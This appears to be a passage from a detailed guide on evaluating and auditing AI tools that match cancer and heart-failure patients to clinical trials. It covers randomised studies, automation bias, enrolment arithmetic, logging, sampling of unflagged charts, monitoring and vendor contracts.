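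Mendel.ai, the model's vendor, funded the trial, and ASCO, the American society of cancer doctors, lists Parikh as having owned stock in the company, advised it and received its research funding. Winship Cancer Institute says the funder had no role in the design, data collection, analysis or interpretation, which is hard to reconcile with a report in Clinical Trials Arena that Mendel.ai conducted the trial with the University of Pennsylvania. Randomisation protects against some kinds of bias, but a hospital should still want a team without ties to the company to repeat the trial, particularly as only two coordinators reviewed the charts, according to Massive Bio's *Joint Human and AI Teams Bring Real-Time Trial Matching*.

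Massive Bio, itself a vendor, cites the conference figures for these results (356 charts, and 76.1% against 71.5%), which differ slightly from the published ones. A more important difference involves an earlier conference report, an interim analysis of 74 patients. Mendel.ai announced it in 2024 as evidence that the model improved both accuracy and speed, but the final analysis confirmed only the improvement in accuracy.

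### Why time savings vary so much

Parikh, in *How Human-AI Teams Can Transform Clinical Trial Eligibility*, suggests that staff saved no time because they spent less time looking for facts but more time checking the model's output. He adds that this checking may have kept them from relying too much on the model.

Fang and colleagues report a much better result for TrialGPT 2.0, a 55% cut in screening time. Their retrospective study covers 288 cases, but they timed screening for only 100 of them, all from the National Cancer Institute. Two clinicians judged nine trials for each patient. One had the tool's help for the first 50 patients and the other for the last 50, so a difference in speed between the two clinicians couldn't explain the result. The average time per patient was 129.8 seconds without the tool and 58.4 seconds with it.

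The times Fang and colleagues reported cover only the decisions about the nine trials, not the time spent reading about the patient, which is most of the work when the record is long. If reading took five minutes, the total would fall by 17%, from about 430 seconds to 358. The patient summaries in this test averaged 325 words, whereas the charts Parikh's staff reviewed took more than half an hour each.

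The two results are compatible because a tool can speed up the comparison of a known patient with several trials without speeding up the review of a long record. The original TrialGPT's 42.6% time saving also came from short descriptions, and Wójcik and colleagues note that nobody has yet shown whether it carries over to routine work. A hospital that runs its own test should measure the time from when the coordinator opens the chart to when she records her decision.

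In an opinion survey, people who had used or reviewed TrialGPT 2.0 rated it 4.54 out of 5 for overall satisfaction but 3.85 for efficiency, the lowest of eight ratings. Opinion surveys don't establish how well a tool works in the clinic.

### When staff accept a wrong answer

A tool can raise staff's average accuracy and still make them less accurate on some criteria. In Parikh's trial, staff judged biomarkers correctly 91% of the time with the model and 81% without it. But the model lowered their accuracy on ECOG performance status, a scale of how active a patient is. Doctors often describe activity indirectly or not at all, as in Anna's record, so it is hard for software to extract.

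Parikh describes two opposite errors. Where the model was badly wrong, staff who used it did worse than staff who worked without it, which is automation bias. On other criteria the model was right but staff didn't believe it, which he calls confirmation bias, and they did worse than the model would have done alone.

A team can measure both errors by separating the decisions on which the tool was right from those on which it was wrong. The numbers in this example are invented:

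| | Decisions | Staff alone correct | Staff with the tool correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool right | 780 | 650 (83%) | 740 (95%) |
| Tool wrong | 220 | 160 (73%) | 120 (55%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 810 (81%) | 860 (86%) |

The tool is less accurate than the staff (78% against 81%), as the model in Parikh's trial was, but the two together are more accurate than either alone. The tool's right answers added 90 correct decisions, but its wrong answers led staff to make 40 errors they would otherwise have avoided. Staff also overruled the tool 40 times when it was right. If most of the 40 errors the tool caused concern one criterion, the hospital can stop showing the tool's answer for that criterion, or have the coordinator record her own answer before seeing the tool's.

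Whether staff wrongly accept or wrongly reject patients also matters. In the timed test of TrialGPT 2.0, clinicians agreed with the reference answers about equally often with the tool's help (94.0%) and without it (94.2%). The worst errors confused a strong match with a poor one:

| | Clinicians with the tool | Clinicians alone | Tool alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor match rated strong | 1 | 14 | 8 |
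| Strong match rated poor | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Fang and colleagues stress that total errors fell from 16 to 5. The entire drop came from fewer poor matches being rated strong, while the number of good options that clinicians dismissed rose from two to four. That rise could easily be chance, and the comparison isn't fully independent because each clinician's answers also helped to set the reference standard. A test should still count wrongly dismissed options separately, because formal screening can't correct those errors.

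The team can also measure automation bias by changing the tool's answers on a few criteria in old charts and counting how many of the changes reviewers notice. The team should tell reviewers beforehand that some answers are false, but not which ones, and should not run the test on patients who are waiting for a trial.

### Eligible for a trial but not advised to join it

A live test shows what doctors do with a correct match. From February to July 2026, Fang and colleagues ran TrialGPT 2.0 alongside the usual trial search at a Chicago tumour board for patients with sequenced cancers. Clinicians and the tool each searched for trials for 27 patients. The board then reviewed both lists together and chose 54 trials to recommend.

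| Who found the trial | Final recommendations |
|---|---|
| Tool only | 37 |
| Clinicians only | 9 |
| Both | 8 |

The clinicians' own search led to a recommendation for 11 of the 27 patients. Adding the tool's list raised that number to 21.

This is good evidence that the clinicians had overlooked useful trials, but it doesn't show how well the board would have done without the tool. Clinicians who know that software is searching may search less thoroughly. The board also apparently knew which list each trial came from, and its final recommendation doesn't prove that a trial suits the patient. A randomised test would give some patients only the normal search, ideally with reviewers who didn't know the source of each trial.

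The tool's 37 additional recommendations also took a lot of reading to find, because it suggested 339 trials, about 13 per patient. The board recommended 45 of them, rejected 12 because the patient was ineligible, and passed over 282 for which the patient was eligible. Its reasons for passing over a trial included that the patient was too frail for an intensive treatment, the doctors preferred standard care or a more targeted drug, the evidence linking the drug to the patient's biomarker was weak, or the board had been asked about a diagnosis rather than a treatment.

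TrialGPT 2.0 had a positive predictive value of 96% for eligibility but only 13% for recommendations. Each hospital gives the tool a policy on which trials to favour, such as preferring treatment trials to diagnostic ones. Clinicians can help improve this policy by picking a reason from a short list whenever they pass over an eligible trial. Some reasons, such as a preference for treatment trials, are easy to write into the policy, but judgements about frailty should stay with the doctor. The hospital should also compare the reasons between patient groups, since clinicians may choose "not feasible" because they assume certain patients won't turn up for visits.

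Eligibility is usually the better measure for a study team filling one trial, because the team wants to hear about every eligible patient and the treating doctor can still advise against the trial.

Three of the 27 cases went the other way, in that every final recommendation came from the clinicians alone. Fang and colleagues attribute this to the tool reading criteria too literally:

- A trial accepted only patients whose cancer was untreated, and the record showed earlier chemotherapy. Doctors had given it when they mistook the lung tumour for the spread of another cancer, so the clinicians considered the lung tumour effectively untreated.
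- A trial required the cancer to have grown on a particular drug, with no other treatment since. The patient had received another treatment in between.
- The tool ranked relevant trials low because the patient was in poor health and had advanced dementia. The clinicians still thought the trials worth discussing.

The first looks like a misreading of the patient's history. The second is less clear, because the tool applied the protocol as written and the trial's own staff might have done the same. Nobody followed these patients to formal screening, so we can't tell whether the clinicians' flexibility would have got anyone into a trial. Fang and colleagues did not measure referrals, consent or enrolment for any of the 27.

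### A randomised test in a recruiting trial

The evidence is stronger for RECTIFIER, the note-reading tool from Mass General Brigham, because researchers randomised its use during recruitment for COPILOT-HF, a trial of a programme to improve drug treatment for heart failure. A database query selected patients with heart failure, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Manual Versus AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Screening Using Large-Language Models (MAPS-LLM)*. Researchers then randomly assigned 4,476 of them to two groups. In one group, RECTIFIER checked the records and staff briefly reviewed those it accepted, while in the other, staff did all the checking.

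Mass General Brigham's *AI Screening for Heart Failure Clinical Trial Speeds Up Enrollment, Study Finds* explains that both groups had the same set period for screening. Staff then phoned the eligible patients without knowing who or what had screened them, so they couldn't try harder for one group. The table combines the group sizes in Becker's Hospital Review's *Mass General Brigham tool streamlines heart trial enrollment* with the results:

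| | RECTIFIER, then staff | Staff alone |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 2,242 | 2,234 |
| Found eligible | 458 (20.4%) | 284 (12.7%) |
| Enrolled | 35 (1.6%) | 19 (0.9%) |
| Enrolled, as a share of those found eligible | 7.6% | 6.7% |

The main outcome was the time to an eligibility decision. HealthDay's *AI-Assisted Screening Tool Speeds Trial Eligibility Determination* (2025) gives a hazard ratio of 1.78, so at any point in the study, patients in the RECTIFIER group reached that decision at about 1.78 times the rate of the others. The hazard ratio for enrolment was 1.79.

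Better accuracy probably explains little of this. In an earlier test on stored records, Aggarwal and Bhatt report, RECTIFIER had a sensitivity of 92.3% and staff had 90.1%. We can use these figures for a rough estimate:

1. If RECTIFIER got through all its charts and found 92.3% of the eligible patients, its group contained 458 / 0.923, or about 496.
2. The groups were random and almost the same size, so the other one should have contained about 494.
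3. If staff had read every chart, they would have found 90.1% of these, or about 445.
4. They found 284, so they had probably got through about 64% of their charts.

On these assumptions, accuracy accounts for about 13 of the 174 additional patients, and reading more charts in the same period accounts for the other 161. This split is approximate because sensitivity may have been different in live use. A hospital that repeats the design should report how many charts each group completed and how many hours staff worked, so that the actual counts can replace this estimate.

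Reading more charts is still a benefit, since few hospitals have time to read them all. But the gain should be much smaller at a hospital whose staff already read every chart, or in a trial with no deadline, where staff would eventually read the remaining charts without the tool. Ozan Unlu, who led the study, said that AI could almost halve the time needed to fill a trial. That would require a large supply of unread charts and enough people to phone the patients.

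The enrolment result is less certain than the eligibility result. By a simple calculation from the counts, the enrolment rate was 1.8 times as high with RECTIFIER as without it, with a 95% interval from about 1.05 to 3.2. The researchers found no significant differences in race, gender or ethnicity between the two groups of participants, but 54 people are far too few to rule out such differences.

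Mass General Brigham also developed the tool, and three of the researchers reported recently acquired equity in the company AIwithCare. The hospital group has since expanded RECTIFIER to more than 20 active or planned uses, in fields from cancer to psychiatry, according to ConsultantLive's *AI Model Outperforms Clinicians in HCM Registry Data Extraction*. Each is a new context of use, and a result from one heart failure trial doesn't validate the tool for the rest.

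### Notifications that did not raise enrolment

Dana-Farber's emails reached far more doctors but had no detectable effect on trial enrolment. Mazor and colleagues randomised 20,707 patients with sequenced tumours, assigning two-thirds to the notification group. When a scan report suggested that a patient's cancer was growing and treatment might soon change, the system emailed the patient's oncologist a list of trials that matched the tumour's genetic changes. The study ran from January 2023 to June 2024, and the outcome measured was enrolment in any treatment trial.

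| Patients compared | Enrolled, notification group | Enrolled, control group | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20,707 | 2.20% | 2.03% | 0.18 (−0.25 to 0.58) |
| 2,127 whose scans met the conditions for an email | 18.05% | 18.50% | −0.45 (−4.01 to 3.02) |
| 2,036 who started a new drug treatment | 22.67% | 20.14% | 2.53 (−1.25 to 6.21) |

The first row was the main result, but it is a weak test because the system sent emails about only 1,102 of the 13,802 patients in the notification group. The other 92% could hardly have benefited. The second row is more informative because it compares patients in both groups who met the conditions for an email. Even among these patients, an increase of more than about three points looks unlikely.

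One comparison did favour the emails. Among patients who started a new treatment, 27.5% of the notification group consented to a trial, against 23.3% of the control group (*p* = 0.04). But Mazor and colleagues made many comparisons without adjusting for their number, so this result could easily be due to chance. The difference in enrolment wasn't significant.

Inaccurate flags don't seem to be the explanation. In 71% of survey responses, oncologists agreed that a new treatment was worth considering, and in another 11% the patient had already changed treatment. These responses cover only 12% of the emails, but a second randomised comparison supports the same conclusion. For half of the notification group, a research assistant checked the emails before they were sent and withheld 23%, mostly because the patient had uncontrolled brain metastases or no measurable tumour. Enrolment was no higher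 in that half than in the half whose emails weren't checked.

The more likely explanation is that oncologists already knew most of what was in the emails. Specialists at a large cancer centre usually know the trials in their field. The emails also left most of the work undone, because somebody still had to check the non-genomic criteria, find out whether the trial had a free place and talk to the patient. Mazor and colleagues think such notices might help more at community hospitals, which have fewer trial specialists.

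The design may also have hidden a small effect. The same oncologists presumably treated patients in both groups, so an email about one patient could have reminded a doctor of a trial that suited a patient in the other group. Randomising doctors or clinics would avoid this but would require more patients, because patients who share a doctor tend to have similar outcomes.

Any study of enrolment needs many patients. By the formula for comparing two groups, an 80% chance of detecting RECTIFIER's difference in the share of eligible patients (12.7% against 20.4%) requires about 360 patients per group. The same chance of detecting its difference in enrolment (0.9% against 1.6%) requires about 4,000 per group. A single hospital will often have to use the share of eligible patients as its main outcome and report enrolment as a secondary result with its confidence interval.

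### Is matching a small part of the problem?

Substantial evidence supports critics of matching tools who argue that finding eligible patients is only a small part of recruitment. More than half of US cancer patients have no suitable trial where they are treated. In Texas, more known eligible patients declined than enrolled. More than 92% of the people RECTIFIER identified as eligible never joined the trial. At Dana-Farber, notifications about matching trials had no measurable effect.

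But large losses after a match don't make better matching useless, because the steps multiply:

Enrolled = eligible patients × share found × share contacted × share of those contacted who enrol

If the last two shares stay the same, finding 60% more patients brings in 60% more participants, however low those shares are. This is roughly what happened with RECTIFIER. It found 61% more eligible patients per person screened, and about the same share of them enrolled as in the other group. Most eligible patients did not enroll, so the 174 additional eligible patients led to 16 additional participants.

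The last two shares stay the same only if staff can handle a longer list. In this invented example, a hospital has 200 eligible patients, and 40% of those whom staff contact will enrol:

| | Found | Contacted | Enrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 100 | 60 | 24 |
| With the tool and more staff time for calls | 160 | 96 | 38 |
| With the tool and no more staff time | 160 | 60 | 24 |

In the last row, the tool works well but enrolment doesn't change. Enrolment also can't rise when a trial is full, because extra matches don't add places.

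The objection therefore applies only to some hospitals. RECTIFIER helped where staff had more charts than they could read and a team was ready to phone the patients. The emails failed where doctors probably knew the trials already and had to do the remaining work themselves. TrialGPT 2.0 may help with a third problem, trials that nobody at the hospital has heard of, because the Chicago board searched a regional list of up to 1,871 trials. It is unknown whether patients will travel to them.

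Before buying a tool, a hospital can find out which case it resembles by reviewing a random sample of old charts. Reviewers identify patients who were eligible for a trial at the time but didn't join, and record why. If the usual reason is that nobody noticed the patient was eligible, a matching tool could help. If most patients declined or the trials were full, the money would probably do more good if spent on transport, flexible appointments or opening more trials.

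## Auditing a tool in use

A tool that passed its tests can get worse without anyone at the hospital noticing. The vendor may replace the model, a clinic may redesign its notes, or a sponsor may amend a protocol. An audit is a periodic check of whether the tool still performs as described in its context of use. Monitoring tracks a few signals every week or month between audits.

Few medical AI products come with a plan for monitoring them after deployment. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a surveillance plan. Many recruitment tools aren't registered with FDA, so the figure may not apply to them, but there is little reason to expect that a larger share of them have plans.

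### The order of an audit

An audit has six steps:

1. Agree the scope and who will do the work.
2. Collect the documents and logs.
3. Rerun a sample of past searches.
4. Review flagged and unflagged patients without seeing the tool's answers.
5. Compare patient groups, with enough eligible patients in each.
6. Report the results and follow them up.

The scope of an audit should name the trials, the period and a question that auditors can answer with data, such as "Did the tool find most of the eligible patients for our three breast cancer trials between January and June?" A question like "Is the tool safe?" is too vague to audit.

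The auditors should also ask staff which other software they use, because an audit limited to the approved tool would miss a coordinator who pastes notes into a public chatbot. Pasting notes this way leaves no audit trail, and Wójcik and colleagues suspect it may be the most common failure.

Auditors shouldn't work for the vendor, own its shares or have chosen the tool for the hospital. A small hospital might use its own quality department or exchange auditors with a nearby hospital. The auditors should draw the samples of patient charts themselves, because a vendor could pick easy ones.

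The auditors then ask for five things:

| Item | What the auditors check |
|---|---|
| Context-of-use statement | Whether staff use the tool in the role it describes |
| Validation report | Which patients, trials and threshold produced the accuracy figures |
| Model and prompt versions, with dates | Whether anyone tested the version now running |
| Dates of the trial list and protocol versions | Whether the tool searched for open trials under the right criteria |
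| Logs | What the tool did with each patient |

Auditors should note any missing item in their report. If the vendor can't say when it changed the model, for example, nobody knows whether the validation report describes the current tool.

### What the log must hold

Wójcik and colleagues want an inspector to be able to reconstruct any decision that AI influenced. The inspector should be able to find the model version, the data it used, its output, the person who reviewed that output, the final decision and what entered the trial's records.

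Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, propose a standard format, MedLog, with nine fields. For Anna and one trial, the entries might be:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Header | Time of the search, record number and a number shared by all steps of the search |
| Model | Model version, prompt version and threshold |
| User | The scheduled job that started the search, and the team that set it up |
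| Target | Anna's patient number and the trial's registry number |
| Inputs | The notes and results available that day, the protocol version and the date of the trial list |
| Internal artifacts | The parsed criteria, retrieved passages and label for each criterion |
| Outputs | The score, verdict and explanation shown to the coordinator |
| Outcomes | Whether staff opened the chart, contacted Anna and enrolled her, with the reason if they did not |
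| Feedback | The coordinator's corrections |

MedLog makes the internal artifacts optional, but an auditor needs them to find the first step that failed. The log can store the inputs as a pointer to Anna's record, provided the hospital can recover the record as it stood on that day. MedLog also opens an entry when the model call starts, so it records failed calls too. Otherwise, an auditor could not distinguish a patient whose record crashed the software from one the tool rejected.

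Noori and colleagues let hospitals save space by keeping detailed traces only for a random sample or for risky cases. A recruitment team should keep a short entry for every patient, and full detail for flagged patients and a random sample of unflagged ones. Keeping detail only for flagged patients would discard the evidence about eligible patients the tool missed.

Large-scale logging is feasible. In one MedLog pilot, a New York health system recorded 2.9 million entries on 791,319 patients in 244 days for a model that predicted whether patients would keep appointments.

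Another pilot, in an intensive care unit in Bern, revealed a failure that staff could not see. The model, meant to warn of failing circulation or breathing, predicted lower risk as the time since a patient's last laboratory test rose from under two hours to over 22, even for patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. A matching tool that drops patients for lack of a recent blood test would fail in the same way. None of the four MedLog pilots involved trial recruitment.

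### Rerunning past searches

The auditors can take about 200 patient-trial pairs from the log, some flagged and some not, and run them again in three ways:

| Model and prompts | Records and trial text | Likely reason if verdicts change |
|---|---|---|
| As logged | As logged | The tool gives inconsistent answers, or the log is incomplete |
| Current | As logged | The new version behaves differently |
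| Current | Current | The new version, the records or the trials have changed |

Comparing the last two rows separates changes in the software from changes in the data. Some verdicts will differ by chance, so the auditors should run each combination twice. The vendor may have retired the old model, in which case the logged outputs are the only evidence of what it did.

A rerun shows whether the tool is stable, which isn't the same as being right. It could miss the same eligible patient every time.

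### Why reviewing flagged patients cannot reveal misses

Coordinators already read flagged charts, so using their decisions to audit the tool takes little extra work. This gives a good estimate of PPV but no information about sensitivity.

ConcertAI's *Digital trial solutions eScreening software to rank patients* describes a review of this kind. Screeners read the 114 highest-scoring charts from a group of 10,156 patients and found that 38 patients met all the criteria the software could check, a PPV of 33%. Reading these charts is not enough to calculate sensitivity, which also depends on how many of the other 10,042 patients were eligible. If one in 1,000 of them was eligible, the list missed about 10 people and its sensitivity was 79%; at one in 100, it missed about 100 and its sensitivity was 28%.

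The auditors therefore have to read unflagged charts too. They mix these with the flagged charts in random order and hide the tool's results from two reviewers, who label the charts as they would for a reference standard.

Suppose a tool searched 10,000 patients for one trial and flagged 400:

| | Patients | Charts reviewed | Eligible in the sample | Estimated eligible in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
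| Flagged | 400 | 100 | 80 (80%) | 320 |
| Unflagged | 9,600 | 300 | 3 (1%) | 96 |
| Total | 10,000 | 400 | 83 | 416 |

The estimated sensitivity is 320 / 416, or 77%. Dividing the sample counts directly would give 80 / 83, or 96%, which is far too high because each flagged chart in the sample represents four patients, while each unflagged chart represents 32.

The estimated number of misses is very uncertain because it depends on just three missed patients in a sample of 300. An exact 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%, or roughly 20 to 280 of the 9,600 unflagged patients. (Wilson's method, which is less cautious with so few cases, gives about 33 to 278.) If the tool correctly flagged 320 patients, the exact interval puts its sensitivity between 53% and 94%.

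### Narrowing the estimate

Reading more charts at random would improve the estimate but take a lot of reviewer time. If reviewers read 1,200 unflagged charts and found 12 eligible patients, the interval would shrink to about 50 to 167 misses. At 20 minutes per chart, the extra 900 charts would take each reviewer 300 hours.

A better way is to leave out patients who cannot be eligible. Suppose a simple query confirms that 7,680 of the 9,600 unflagged patients are outside the trial's age limits. All the misses must then be among the other 1,920, and the auditors can take their 300 charts from that group:

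| Source of the 300 charts | Eligible in the sample | Estimated misses (95% interval) | Sensitivity if 320 were found |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 9,600 unflagged patients | 3 (1%) | 96 (20 to 280) | 77% (53% to 94%) |
| The 1,920 within the age limits | 15 (5%) | 96 (54 to 156) | 77% (67% to 86%) |

This is about as good as reading 1,200 charts at random, but it works only for facts that the hospital records reliably for every patient. For example, excluding patients because they have no code for oestrogen receptors would have hidden some of the patients the Texas query missed.

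The auditors can also read more charts from patients who are more likely to have been missed, such as those who scored just below the threshold or have incomplete records. Suppose 84 of the 96 misses are among the 1,200 patients who scored just below the threshold. Reading 150 of these charts and 150 of the other 8,400 would lower the standard error of the estimated number of misses from 55 patients to 36. In that estimate, each chart near the threshold would count for eight patients and each of the others for 56.

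Skipping the low scores altogether would be a mistake, because the tool may have misread an eligible patient's note and given that patient a very low score. Even if reviewers checked 150 low-scoring charts and found no eligible patients, the tool could still have missed up to about 200 eligible patients among all those with low scores.

### Reporting and following up

The audit report should give the counts behind every percentage, the confidence intervals and the versions tested, and list anything the vendor refused to provide. It should also say who will fix each problem and by what date.

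In the example, the auditors have found three eligible patients whom the tool missed. If the trial is still open, staff should tell the patients' doctors straight away. About 93 more are probably still unidentified, and staff can use the three known cases to help find them. If the tool missed all three because their HER2 results were in scanned reports, staff can check the chart of every unflagged patient who has a scanned report. The next audit should use new patients to test whether the repair worked.

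### Monitoring between audits

Five kinds of change deserve particular attention:

| Change | What could go wrong | Early signal |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The tool reads the same note differently | Different verdicts on a fixed set of test cases |
| New note template | Doctors record activity level in a box the tool doesn't read | More "unknown" labels for that criterion |
| New laboratory code | The tool stops finding kidney results | The share of patients with a result drops overnight |
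| Protocol amendment | The tool applies the old limit | The logged protocol version is out of date |
| Different patient mix | More patients arrive with records from elsewhere | A change in referral sources, missing data or PPV |

Dolin and colleagues argue for separate statistical tests for changes in the data and for loss of performance. In trial matching, either can happen without the other. A new laboratory code changes the data, but it may not affect performance if no current trial requires that test. A protocol amendment can make previously correct answers wrong even though the patients' records have not changed.

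A tool can also keep ranking patients well while its scores become less accurate. *Toward universal representations of the living* cites research on models of kidney injury that still separated high-risk from low-risk patients, even as their predicted probabilities became less and less accurate. If a matching tool's scores drifted downwards, a fixed threshold would flag fewer and fewer eligible patients.

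The team should also track how people use the tool. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* divides monitoring into technical, clinical and organisational signals. For a recruitment tool, these could include failed runs, the share of flagged patients whom coordinators reject, and the number of flagged charts that nobody has opened.

None of these signals directly measures how many eligible patients the tool misses. One easy check is to look up everyone who joined a trial by another route, such as a doctor's own referral, and see whether the tool had already flagged them. If it had flagged only 18 of the last 30, something is probably wrong. A good result is less informative than a bad one, because patients whom doctors notice may be easier to find than the rest. The team can also read 25 randomly chosen unflagged charts a month, or 300 a year, which takes one reviewer about eight hours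 a month.

Feedback from staff can't replace an audit. In *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) collected 107 comments on Hyperscribe, a tool that turns recorded consultations into chart entries. The share of comments reporting errors fell from 79% to 30% over three months as engineers fixed problems. Those clinicians could see every entry the tool wrote, but coordinators don't see the patients a matching tool leaves out.

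Too many alarms are also a problem. If a team tracks 20 signals each week and investigates any that fall outside their usual 95% range, it should expect one false alarm a week. With limits set at three standard deviations, it should expect one about every 18 weeks, if the signals roughly follow a normal distribution. The team would take longer to notice small changes, so the wider limits suit signals that rarely affect patients.

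Hospitals that use one LLM for several jobs can share some of the auditing between them. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* proposes monitoring the abilities that different tasks have in common, such as summarising or finding information. If a hospital's letter-writing software starts confusing dates after a model update, the recruitment team should check how its tool handles washout periods, which also depend on dates.

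### When to revalidate or stop

The amount of retesting depends on what has changed:

- **A new model or prompt:** run the fixed test cases before staff use the new version.
- **A new template or laboratory code:** recount the available data and test the criteria that use them.
- **A protocol amendment:** test the changed criteria, then search again, because patients whom the tool rejected earlier may now qualify.
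- **A new disease, hospital or role:** treat it as a new context of use and validate the tool again.

Shah and colleagues show why a model update needs its own test. They scored seven versions of Hyperscribe on the same 823 cases. Three rounds of changes to its prompts and design only moved the median score from 84.0% to 83.3%. The next version, with newer models, scored 94.7%. That update raised the score, but a hospital can't know in advance whether an update will raise or lower it.

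Clinicians spent 919 hours preparing the test cases, including training. Running and scoring each version then cost about $3,600. Most of the expense is therefore a one-time cost, although a team that keeps adjusting its tool to the same cases will eventually need new ones.

Wójcik and colleagues list five reasons to suspend or retire a tool: performance below an agreed threshold, drift, a change of model or vendor without revalidation, a security incident, and a sponsor's withdrawal of consent to its use. They want hospitals to agree on these conditions before using the tool. They also allow no ineligible participants in the official screening log during a pilot.

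They set no comparable limit for missed patients, asking only that the hospital report sensitivity and compare it with its current process. A tool could therefore meet the limit on ineligible patients by flagging almost nobody. A hospital should add its own minimum sensitivity and state how it will treat uncertainty. If sensitivity is estimated at 77%, with an interval from 53% to 94%, a rule to stop below 75% would leave it unclear whether to stop. The hospital could read more charts when the interval includes the minimum, and suspend the tool when the whole interval is below it.

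Suspension is one of several options. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* lists review, recalibration, retraining, restriction and withdrawal, depending on the risk. A hospital could stop a tool from excluding patients but still use it to sort a work list. Whatever it chooses, staff need another way to search for matches, and someone should recheck the patients the tool has screened since its last satisfactory test.

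### Published frameworks and the lack of public audits

*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) sets out the main framework for auditing medical algorithms and suggests three kinds of test. Exploratory error analysis looks for patterns in the mistakes, subgroup testing compares types of patients or cases, and adversarial testing uses inputs designed to make the system fail. For a matching tool, an adversarial input could be a note that says "no evidence of stroke". Liu and colleagues want developers and users to share responsibility for the audit. Liu says in University of Birmingham's *AI in health* that health staff can use the results to improve a system or withdraw it.

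*Holding artificial intelligence to account* (Lancet Digital Health, 2022) describes an audit of software that detects hip fractures. Before any clinical use, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that its sensitivity fell at the threshold fixed in advance and identified conditions in which it failed repeatedly. An auditor of a recruitment tool has more steps to trace than an auditor of image software, which gives one answer per scan.

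Wójcik and colleagues propose a scheme for trial sites in which a tool starts in research use, moves to a pilot alongside the existing process, and enters controlled use only after meeting agreed thresholds. The site keeps a file covering 11 topics, including data quality, local validation, training and vendor checks. Wójcik and colleagues also ask people to review every output for eligibility decisions. If that includes rejections, staff would have to read all 10,000 charts in the example above and the tool would save little time, but if it doesn't, the review can't catch eligible patients the tool missed. Reviewing a sample of unflagged patients is a practical compromise.

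US hospitals also have September 2025 guidance on responsible AI from CHAI and the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals. *ClinicalBench* (2026) calls it the operative governance standard for clinical AI. The guidance covers healthcare AI in general, so a recruitment team would still have to work out how to sample patients for its own trials.

No complete independent audit of a recruitment tool in routine use appears to be public, but one may be under way in Indiana. Regenstrief Institute's *Collaborative Impact* mentions a "technical audit" as part of Indiana University Health's rollout of a matching platform. The audit, led by Regenstrief's chief data scientist, Jiang Bian, is meant to examine how the platform handles varied records, free-text cancer notes and changing criteria.

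In *A prospective pragmatic evaluation of automatic trial matching tools*, Gueguen, Olgiati and colleagues (2025) tested publicly available tools on successive patients at the molecular tumour board of the Centre Léon Bérard, a French hospital. They warn that errors can lead to patients being approached too often and then disappointed. Such a test helps a hospital choose between tools, but an audit would also examine an installed tool's logs and what staff did with its results.

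### Vendor access and trade secrets

An auditor can measure accuracy without seeing the source code. The hospital runs its own patients' records through the tool and compares the answers with expert review. To explain the errors, the auditor also needs the prompts, the parsed criteria and the retrieved passages.

A vendor may reasonably want to keep its prompts secret. It can show the auditors its prompts under a confidentiality agreement and still let them publish the accuracy figures and types of error. It shouldn't get a veto over the results. If the vendor refuses access altogether, the audit report should say that nobody outside the company could examine the causes of the errors.

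Hospitals have the most bargaining power before they sign. A contract should give them:

- notice of every model and prompt change, with time to test it
- complete logs, including unflagged patients, in a format they can export
- permission to run test cases and publish the results
- the right to suspend the tool without penalty.

Many hospitals won't choose the tool themselves. Wójcik and colleagues expect sponsors to require particular software while the site remains accountable for running the trial properly. In that case, the site should ask the sponsor for the same terms before the trial opens. Small sites may also need the sponsor to pay for the audit, since most trial budgets don't cover it.

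### Questions about the Massive Bio evaluation

Massive Bio says its matching system reached an F1 score of 0.82 in 3,804 patients with metastatic cancer during routine care in 2024. This is one of the largest evaluations of a matching tool, and examining it is good practice for an auditor. CancerNetwork's *Closing the Trial Access Gap* (2026) reports sensitivity and specificity of about 84% each, measured against two oncologists' judgements.

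An audit should first establish which patient-trial pairs those figures describe. Oncologists confirmed 75% of the system's 23,912 candidate pairs. But a sensitivity and specificity of 84% give an F1 score of 0.82 only if about 43% of the tested pairs are eligible. If 75% were eligible, the score would be 0.89. The accuracy figures therefore seem to come from a different set of pairs, which is consistent with *Agentic systems in computational pathology* describing a test on held-out pairs.

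Massive Bio's chief executive, Selin Kurnaz, describes the result as "an F1 of 0.82 across more than 17,000 confirmed matches". That can't be right as worded, because F1 depends on wrong matches and misses, and confirmed matches include neither.

The 84% sensitivity figure depends on how the team counted misses. The system considered about six candidate trials per patient, while Massive Bio says its platform covers more than 19,000. If the oncologists judged only these candidates, a suitable trial that the system never selected would not count as a miss, and the true sensitivity could be well below 84%. An auditor would ask how the team chose the held-out patient-trial pairs and whether anyone searched for suitable trials outside the candidate list.

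CancerNetwork also reports that the system sends about 25% of cases to people for review. The auditor should find out whether the 84% describes the software alone or its results after that review.

The two oncologists who judged the matches agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.92, but they may have agreed because both had seen the system's answer. Neither Massive Bio nor CancerNetwork says whether they had, or who employed them. ASCO's disclosures for an earlier conference abstract on the evaluation list six authors, all of whom led or worked for Massive Bio. Their results may still be accurate, but they had an interest in how the test defined a match and a miss.

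The company's claims about time also need checking. Co-founder Arturo Loaiza-Bonilla and a colleague write on Massive Bio's website that oncologists could sign off the matches in about an hour instead of thousands of hours. The study reports 30 minutes per patient, half of it clinical review, which comes to about 950 hours of review for 3,804 patients. Keeping the system's medical rules up to date takes another 20 hours of a curator's time and four of an oncologist's each month, according to CancerNetwork.

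An outside team could settle most of these questions with a fairly small test. It could draw 100 of the 3,804 patients at random and, without consulting the system, pick ten trials that were open at the time. Independent oncologists would then judge all 1,000 patient-trial pairs before seeing the system's output. Any eligible pair that the system had rejected or never considered would count as a miss.
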